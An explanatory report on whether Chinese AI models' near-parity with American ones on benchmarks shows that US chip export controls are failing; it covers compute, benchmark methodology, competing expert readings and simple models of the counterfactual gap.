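# What narrowing US–China AI benchmark gaps show about chip export controls

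## Background: chip controls, Chinese models and how benchmarks work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The stated aims of these export controls include keeping an American lead and slowing China's development of rival capabilities. Chinese companies have meanwhile released a series of AI models that score close to the best American ones on many public tests, called benchmarks. People disagree about whether the close scores are evidence that the controls are failing. Following that debate requires some idea of what the chips do and how benchmarks are scored.

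### What the chips are for

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, over trillions of words of text, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) running at once, and the computing power used is called compute. Labs buy so much of it because of the "scaling laws", the empirical finding that performance improves predictably as parameters, data and training compute grow. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares the training compute of American and Chinese models in 2025. Among the models it covers, the American one that used the most was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The top Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 3% as much. Estimates of capital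 spending also show the US ahead, but they vary considerably. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while one estimate for China's major cloud providers is less than $40 billion and another for China is $98 billion.

Performance does not rise in proportion to compute, though. Luong describes diminishing returns to model size, and designs that use less compute. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only a small part of the network works on any given token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion of them per token. So two models can differ thirtyfold in training compute but only slightly in score.

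Training the final model is only one use of a lab's chips. Researchers first try out ideas in smaller runs, and many of those ideas fail, so a lab with fewer chips gets fewer attempts. After the main run comes post-training, in which the model practises tasks such as programming and the training procedure reinforces whatever succeeded. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Labs also need chips to run the finished model for users. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, see competition expanding from developing models towards using them at this larger scale. A benchmark tests one finished model, so its result doesn't show whether the developer had enough chips to run that model for many customers or to try out a successor.

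### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for chipmaking machines and advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. In October 2023 it added the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the 2022 thresholds, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. In spring 2025 it controlled the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, but it approved H20 sales that summer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2026 it opened the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 tightened controls on overseas computing by requiring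 suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips, wherever the data centre is, if they know that the centre will give Chinese companies remote use of more than a set amount of computing power.

Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips. The main difference between the H800 and the H100 was that Nvidia had slowed the H800's link between chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 freely to China until the controls were revised in October 2023. R1's scores therefore came from a model built on chips that the first version of the controls allowed.

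Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in third countries without importing them, and the loss of that option already threatens to delay some releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Whether all such arrangements were lawful is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the new rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Either way, the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 don't show what China builds without American chips.

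### The companies and their models

Three Chinese developers appear repeatedly in the evidence: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). All three release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

A Chinese developer may also sell access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, but outside developers could not yet inspect or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

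The table gives the date each model's developer first offered it. Several of the Chinese dates come from a timeline in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026). "By" marks the date of a test or comparison that included the model, which may have been released earlier.

| Model | Developer | First offered | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Ran on H800 chips |
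| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | Reasoning version of Kimi K2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | By April 2026 | US government testers evaluated it that month |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | American rival of Kimi K3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Open-weight |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July 2026 | American rival of Kimi K3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
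| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | Successor to GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | Level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By October 2026 | American rival of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | By October 2026 | American rival of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | K3 with more post-training; weights on 4 November |
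| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Highest-scoring public model in December 2026 |

At the start of December 2026 American models led Chinese ones, though the size of the lead depended on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on that index and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached about three months before. Kimi was ahead of the best American open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323. A comparison of "Chinese" with "American" models is often in practice a comparison of open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons cover only the public frontier, meaning the best capability among released models. Raschka adds that labs may have reached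 the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Raschka chose the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from one version to the next. For example, Luong reports that Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Intelligence Index in January 2026, but those scores would not be comparable with a 47 on a later version.

### How a tester arrives at a score

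The simplest kind of benchmark is static, meaning it has a fixed list of questions with known answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The tester gives the model each question with standard instructions, a program finds the chosen letter in the reply, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Guessing randomly among the four options gets about 25%.

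Even a score this simple is subject to chance error. If a model's underlying success rate is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 198, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 3 points if their errors are independent. Usually they are not, because models tend to miss the same questions. In that case, comparing the models question by question is more precise. A two-point lead on a test of this size is weak evidence that one model is better.

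An agentic test gives the model a task and a computer to do it on. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model works at a command line with limited resources and succeeds only if the result passes strict checks specific to that task. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 would amount to less than one task on a test of a hundred tasks.

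A language model by itself only produces text, so an agentic test needs surrounding software, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness turns the model's text into commands, runs them, feeds back the output and trims the record when it grows too long for the model to process. The same model can score differently in two harnesses if, for example, one allows another try after a failed command and the other ends the attempt. No choice of harness is neutral, because a common harness may suit one model better than another, while using each developer's own harness means the score reflects both the model and its software.

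The tester also has to decide how many tokens the model may generate. Current models reason at length before they answer, and an agent can use a very large number of tokens on one task. A low token limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, and a higher one tends to raise scores, though not equally for every model. The tester could limit spending instead, which would give cheaper models more tokens. By Luong's figures, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens when GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, so the same budget would have bought about four times as many tokens from Kimi K2.5.

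Developers run many of the tests themselves, and much of what Luong lists as high performance by Chinese labs is self-reported. For example, Moonshot's launch page for K3.1 Pro reports a score of 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, a benchmark Moonshot owns, up from 55.95% for K3. These scores are reasonable evidence that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 at the kind of work Moonshot cares about, but they don't reliably show how it compares with other developers' models.

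Outside testers include companies such as Artificial Analysis and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, using its own suite of benchmarks. An outside tester can test every model under the same conditions but still has to define what counts as the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the index scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for "deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback is typically a second model that takes over some requests, so these scores partly measure a product rather than a single model.

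### Public, held-out and fresh questions

Anyone can download GPQA Diamond's questions and answers, so the questions, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have derived. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

A held-out test avoids the problem by keeping the questions from developers. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, publishes some of its ARC-AGI visual puzzles for practice and keeps others back for scoring. This protection is incomplete when a model runs only on the developer's servers, because the tester must send the questions there. With open weights, testers can keep the questions private if they have machines that can run the model, but that condition is hard to meet for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody outside Moonshot could test K3 this way during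 the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights. Kimi Code Bench is also private, but Moonshot holds the questions and uses them to grade its own models.

A fresh test uses questions written or collected after the model's training data was complete, so a test that is fresh for one model may not be fresh for a later one. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has new problems every year. Luong records gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and names DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as the first open model at that level. The contest took place in July 2025, so the problems were certainly fresh for any model with training data from before then. They may also have been fresh for V3.2-Speciale, but DeepSeek released it in December, so the dates alone don't guarantee it.

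### From a score gap to the effect of a policy

Even when two models take the same uncontaminated test under the same conditions, a ten-point gap does not show how much more the better model can do. The ten points may come from a handful of odd questions or from a whole class of work that only one model can manage. In Mozilla's figures for 1 September 2026, the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on the Artificial Analysis index and by five on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. These figures do not conflict, since the scales differ, and neither converts into an amount of useful work.

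Benchmarks also cover only some of what people want from a model, and they favour tasks with answers a tester can check. On launch day, Axios cautioned that early results might overstate K3's reliability in real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era and that a single fixed set misleads when applied to models from several years.

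Some score gaps reflect what a developer decided to withhold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model, one of which, Fable, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A hacking test of Fable 5.2 against K3.1 Pro would therefore partly measure the two companies' decisions about misuse.

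Even an exact measure of the capability gap between American and Chinese models would not show the effect of the export controls. That effect is the difference between how capable Chinese models are now and how capable they would have been if China could have bought the chips freely, which nobody can observe. If Chinese models are six months behind today, they might have been level with American models without the controls, or still six months behind. The gap would also shrink if American labs slowed down for reasons unrelated to the controls.

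The controls may have contributed to some of the efficiency reflected in the scores. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 rules, China's relative research emphasis grew in areas that make better use of scarce compute, such as model compression and more efficient fine-tuning. They present this as an association and do not claim causation. If the controls did cause the shift, part of the narrowing in benchmark scores is a side effect of chip scarcity, and is therefore poor evidence that chips were not scarce.

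## The two readings and who holds them

Much of the current commentary on close benchmark scores dates from July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came near the best public American models on many tests. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this strong was another six months away. Elon Musk had suggested one might come by the first quarter of 2027.

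People explain the narrowing gap in two main ways. The failure reading is that export controls are not holding Chinese AI back. The follower reading is that Chinese labs are using fewer resources to copy abilities that American labs have already demonstrated, but still lag on harder work because they have less compute. Many commentators accept parts of both, and some who seem to be judging the controls are arguing about something else.

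### The failure reading

One reading is that the chip restrictions are not working. Washington imposed them to keep Chinese models well behind American ones, and on this view Chinese models are no longer well behind.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, follows these steps closely. It accepts that there could be good reason to deny a rival a model with strong hacking abilities. But it argues that after three years of tightening restrictions on GPUs and chipmaking equipment, no durable gap had opened and the existing one had narrowed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputed the same assumption before K3 appeared, citing a fall in the gap from an estimated 12–14 months to roughly two or three.

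K3 was the most striking example yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by saying that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It said American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months, such as CAISI's in April. CAISI had tested a different company's model, so the change since April is less dramatic than it looks. Axios also gave reasons for caution: Chinese companies had smuggled in restricted chips, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and American labs had newer systems on the way.

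Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. According to the report, the conventional wisdom had been a lag of six to eight months, but the gap had now closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Fedasiuk sounded less sure in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), where he said "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". Chow also wrote that the lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

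Those who hold the failure reading must also explain how a lab with few chips could do so well. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs...* reports an explanation from Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind. Somaia argues that the export controls and the vast American spending on data centres rest on the same assumption, that computing power determines capability. Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, developed its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough GPUs. In Somaia's view, a small lab "with taste" can reduce the compute it needs to make a frontier model, "even if it can't afford to serve one". If this is right, stricter enforcement would not make the policy work, because the shortage itself encourages labs to find ways to use less compute.

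David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs a presidential council of science advisers, is harder to classify. He called K3's results "concerning" the day after the launch, but Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* shows that he was complaining about rules for American companies, such as bans on new data centres and a proposal that federal agencies approve models before release. He endorsed a "pro-export" policy, which is consistent with selling more American technology abroad, but did not argue that K3 proved the chip controls had failed.

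Other commentators did draw a conclusion about the controls. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 underscored the limits of the chip rules. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote in its online journal that the strategy of restricting China "has shown its limits", and that the US would have to "out-build" China in talent, compute and infrastructure. Unlike Somaia, Rostoum still expects whoever has the most compute to win.

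### The follower reading

About a week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells analysis of the chip industry, wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Early assessments of K3 still put it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the statement was not strictly wrong, but it had led readers to expect a larger gap. The Decoder reported that the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, said after the launch that a very talented small team with strong research had made up for much of its compute deficit. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs outside China, which made some of the restrictions pointless.

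Anthropic published a much fuller version of this reading, *2028* (2026), two months before K3. The paper starts from the claim that compute is the most important input to AI, and that better algorithms do not replace it because the experiments that lead to them also take compute. Anthropic expects the advantage of having more chips to compound as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic also argues that China is far short of compute. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close anyway because they have excellent researchers, get American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres, and distil American models. It says the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it cut off access to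 the chips and stopped the distillation.

Anthropic can therefore call the controls "incredibly successful" and also say they "have not gone far enough". It is comparing the present with a world without controls, in which it believes China would have matched or overtaken the US. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models that compete with Kimi and says Chinese labs are copying them. That is a reason to check its figures, especially on how much distillation contributed, but it does not affect whether Anthropic's point about experiments is right.

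Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applied the same reasoning to K3 in an interview with the council's president (Froman 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). He puts China six to eight months behind and says it is "exploiting every avenue available" to stay there, including distillation and, according to the White House, prohibited American chips in Thailand. He concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its position. Distillation can replace only part of training, and a lab still needs chips for the rest and for running the finished model. McGuire therefore wants to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. He also wants the government to keep Chinese models out of American businesses.

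McGuire also acknowledges that China "is not falling further behind". This concession matters because the compounding advantage that Anthropic describes should widen the gap over time. McGuire answers that the controls leak and that the American lead will grow over the next year.

Followers can also avoid much of the cost of finding an innovation without doing anything illicit. Epoch AI describes how knowledge may "spill over" to labs with little compute through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and attempts to reconstruct an advance from public information. There may also be a "four minute mile" effect, in which the news that something is possible is enough to make other labs work hard on it. Epoch notes, though, that these savings make it easier for a follower to leapfrog the leader.

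The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, doubts that K3 was as surprising as people thought. A preliminary, unofficial estimate on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks put the model exactly on the Chinese trend. After allowing for benchmark scores that overstate its ability, thezvi thinks K3 may be about as good as expected for a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had improved its model by making it much bigger, and "it should be a while before they can do it again". On this account, people were surprised because their forecasts had been too low.

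### Between the two

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks compute is a real constraint but leaves much unexplained. In April he told a congressional committee that China's top models lagged by "several months or more". After K3, Chan (2026) said in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that it had become much harder to argue that Chinese labs keep up through distillation alone, and pointed to the talent and resources going into Chinese AI.

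Chan told Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the controls had nonetheless "constrained compute capacity" for the Chinese labs, and that the labs "talk about it all the time". A lab that lacks the compute to serve every customer has a reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Chan thinks the shortage makes publishing weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain why the labs do it.

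Nathan Lambert, who favours open models and used to build them at the research institute Ai2, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months, a debated estimate, to perhaps three to five months. Lambert believes distillation contributed relatively little at most, and credits ordinary good work on data, algorithms and training. Moonshot says changes of this kind made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

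Lambert nevertheless agrees with several points in the follower reading. Chinese labs have far less compute. When Lambert visited Moonshot, researchers there were shocked by a joking estimate that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines to use. Lambert has also heard that Chinese labs get meaningful amounts of training compute by getting around the controls. These labs have had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their chips for training, and catching up takes fewer resources than inventing what comes next. Yet Lambert thinks K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright.

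Two employees of Moonshot's competitors came to similar views. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, found that K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in agentic coding, which would mean a lag of roughly four to six months. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Their employers would benefit from the opposite view, so their praise is better evidence than praise from Moonshot's admirers. These are still early impressions, and Ball's comparison covers only agentic coding.

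### The same argument over DeepSeek R1

Both readings had already appeared after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced with o1. A March 2025 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that R1 had replicated o1 a month after OpenAI unveiled it, seemingly at a fraction of the cost. The interval was four months counting from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024. The article took R1 as a sign that few technical barriers remained at the frontier. It also said that OpenAI's newest models still led "only because they have access to vastly more computing resources", which is close to the follower reading.

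People who say the controls have failed can want either stricter controls or none. In its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation said that the controls had "failed to curtail China's access to frontier AI capabilities", and pointed to GPU sales to China and to Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia. It seems to have objected that too many chips were getting through, whereas the Lawfare essay rejects the whole idea of denying China the technology.

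Markets also fell briefly after R1's release, as sceptics reasoned that if a good model needed so little compute, the world would soon have too much of it. The Decoder points out that demand for compute instead rose as DeepSeek's own model helped make reasoning models popular. Government policy went in both directions, with Washington reversing its position on Nvidia's H20 chip later that year.

R1 and K3 are different kinds of evidence, however. Interconnects attributes R1's success to a quick switch to a new type of model, and K3's to applying known methods at large scale. A chip shortage should hurt most at large scale, so K3 is the harder case for anyone who thinks Chinese labs have too little compute to compete. DeepSeek used H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed, so R1 raised the question of whether the rules were strict enough. The White House says that Moonshot had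 access to prohibited chips. If that is true, K3 raises the question of whether the US can enforce the rules.

Estimates of the gap changed less between the two models than the headlines suggest. The Foundation's article put it at six to nine months at most in March 2025, and McGuire put it at six to eight months in July 2026. These are different people's judgments rather than repeated measurements, but they do not show the US lead steadily collapsing.

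### Opposite policies from one model

Within a week of K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of running a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models. Quartz (2026) reported that Kratsios also said Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the distillation "IP theft", and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

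The chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the restricted chips, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei said the company had never advocated banning them.

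According to Chow, many in Washington saw three difficult questions after K3: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to spread American AI abroad. Loosening the chip controls was not one of them. In November the government tightened the controls with its rule on overseas data centres, a step Anthropic had requested in May, before K3's launch.

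### Three meanings of "working"

SemiAnalysis has published a claim for each side. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". They judged the controls by whether China could manufacture advanced chips. In 2026 the firm wrote about whether Chinese labs had enough compute to reach the frontier. The two claims are compatible because a country can make progress in chipmaking and still have far too few chips. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, separately considers China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure when judging the controls. Benchmark scores are direct evidence only about the sophistication of models.

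Even people who care mainly about AI models can mean at least three things when they say the controls are "working." The strictest meaning is denial, in which the controls work only if China does not obtain the capability at all. By that standard the controls have seriously failed, since China now has K3, a model roughly in the class of recent leading US models. But the main defenders of the controls do not promise lasting denial. In Anthropic's best scenario for 2028, China gets the newest American capabilities a year or two late.

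Delay is a weaker aim, and its value depends on what the leader does with the time. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A head start of even a few months would let defenders make such repairs before an attacker had a similar model. People who expect the same delay can still judge it differently. Rostoum thinks restricting chips provides "a handful of years of lead time" and counts this as a limitation because China will catch up eventually, while Anthropic would be very happy with a lead half that long.

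The controls might also work by limiting how widely China can run its models, even if the best of them are as good as America's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units, and each costs more. American companies had spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China could produce competitive models with less total compute, but it would have less left for experiments and for serving users. ChinaTalk published the same argument as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Despite its title, the article expects the American advantage in compute to matter a great deal.

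Fedasiuk, who wrote "China has caught up in frontier AI", holds a similar combination of views. In an August 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast Faster, Please!, Fedasiuk said that the American system produces about 20 times as much compute as China's, but expects that ratio to fall to about eight by 2028, when China might be able to meet a third of its own demand. The best models may be getting easier to build, but running them at scale still takes "tons of compute". Fedasiuk therefore considers a gap of weeks between the best models compatible with a very large American advantage.

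Moonshot's experience fits this view. Within days of launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. About a week later it published the weights, which let any company with suitable machines run the model. Chan calls this "an amplifying effect", in which Moonshot benefits from computing capacity that others have paid for. A chip shortage in China therefore limits how many customers Moonshot can serve itself, but has much less effect on how many people use K3. McGuire observes that almost all the chips able to run a model of this size come from American firms, and proposes that export controls bar anyone in the world from using those chips to run Chinese models.

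## Why a narrowing gap fits both readings

Suppose the best Chinese model is G₁ months behind the best American one, and would have been G₀ months behind without the export controls. The effect of the controls is then G₁ − G₀. Benchmarks give an estimate of G₁, but nothing measures G₀.

A three-month US lead on the leaderboards (G₁ = 3) doesn't show how much the controls have affected the gap. If the lead would also have been three months without them (G₀ = 3), the controls have not changed the gap. If China would have been three months ahead without them (G₀ = −3), the controls have set China back by six months relative to the United States.

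### Estimating the gap without controls

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised this problem in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek R1. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, it calls it "entirely possible" that China would already lead without the controls. Before they took effect, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than their US counterparts and nearly matched them in highly cited papers and data centre spending. That makes the possibility worth taking seriously, but patents and papers are a loose guide to who will build the best model, and CSIS gives no figure for G₀.

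CSIS also points out that without the controls, Chinese labs would have had more chips and American labs fewer. Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so any chip it sold to China would have meant one fewer for another buyer, usually an American one.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers how much progress China would have made without controls for chipmaking, but not for models. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine, the tool that makes the most advanced chips, in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale under American pressure. The article reasons that SMIC would then have bought more of these machines and could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. For models, it concludes directly from close benchmark scores that the chip controls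 "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". That may be true, but the article doesn't estimate how good those models would have been with more chips.

Economists often estimate what would have happened without a policy by using a comparison group that the policy did not affect. Jin and colleagues did something similar with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects to work on them, in the weeks around major US policy events. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for US-associated projects. This supports a link between the events and Chinese interest in open models. The method would work badly for frontier capability, because very few labs are near the frontier and, if CSIS is right about the chip supply, the controls also changed what American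 labs could buy.

Chips are easier to model than capability. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve times. Converting that advantage into a lag in months takes further assumptions. Suppose labs in both countries know the same algorithms, the ratio *r* between their compute stays fixed, and effective compute (chips multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows by a factor *g* each year. The follower then trails the leader by ln *r* / ln *g* years. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates of 4.6-fold annual growth from more computing resources and threefold growth from better algorithms, which together make *g* 13.8. A sixfold disadvantage then means a lag of about eight months and a twelvefold one about eleven, so strict enforcement would add only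 about three months.

These figures are rough, partly because Rhodium's ratio covers all compute, not just the compute labs use for training. But eight months is well above the three that Raschka measured in December 2026. Supporters of the follower reading can attribute the difference to copying, while supporters of the failure reading can argue that compute matters less than the formula implies.

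### Four possible situations

Export controls are effective, in the sense used here, if Chinese models would have been noticeably better relative to American ones without them. The gap could be small or large whether or not the controls are effective.

| | Controls effective | Controls not effective |
|---|---|---|
| Gap small | China has the talent and money to lead, and a chip shortage holds it to rough parity | Chinese labs get enough chips anyway, or need fewer than people assumed |
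| Gap large | Chinese labs know what to do but lack the compute to do it | Chinese labs lag because of money, data, management or a later start, and more chips would help little |

The controls could be effective even if China reached parity, and some of their defenders believe something close to this. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that if Washington eased the controls, China would catch up and then "race quickly past" the United States. On that view, a tie would be a success for the policy.

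If unequal access to chips explains a large gap, giving China more chips should shrink it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that three million H200s in 2026 would help Chinese labs close the gap with leading American models. It calculates that these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

A large gap may have nothing to do with chips. No export control keeps chips from Amazon, yet on 3 December 2026 its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Google was already behind the Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index. These facts don't explain why Chinese labs lag, but they show that a company can fall months behind without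 export controls causing it.

Several other causes are plausible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term path of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". AI Frontiers mentions press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, perhaps partly because state-owned firms have run their data centres badly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and cites smuggling as only part of the reason.

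Money and chips are hard to separate, though. According to CSIS, Chinese firms spent nearly as much as American firms on data centres before the controls, but far less in 2025. The controls may be one reason, since they block sales of chips that Chinese firms might otherwise have spent billions on.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds held before the result by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

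The numbers below are illustrative. Three hypotheses start out equally likely: (A) China has reached parity despite the controls, (B) it lags because of chips, and (C) it lags for other reasons, such as money, data or a later start. A tester then finds that Chinese models nearly match US models on saturated tests, where the best models all score near the maximum, but lag on held-out tests.

| | A: parity | B: lag from chips | C: lag from other causes |
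|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of near-parity on saturated tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a lag on held-out tests | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product of the three | 0.090 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Final probability | 19% | 40% | 40% |

Each final probability is its column's product divided by the sum of the three products. Multiplying assumes that, under each hypothesis, the result on one kind of test doesn't make the result on the other more or less likely.

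Near-parity on saturated tests is weak evidence because scores bunch near the maximum whether or not the models are equally good. The likelihood ratio of A to B is only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which by itself would raise A from 33% to 36%. The held-out lag has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so it counts against parity. The 0.3 allows for the chance that two equally capable models differ on a particular set of questions. If that chance were 0.6, the held-out lag would lower A only from 36% to 33%.

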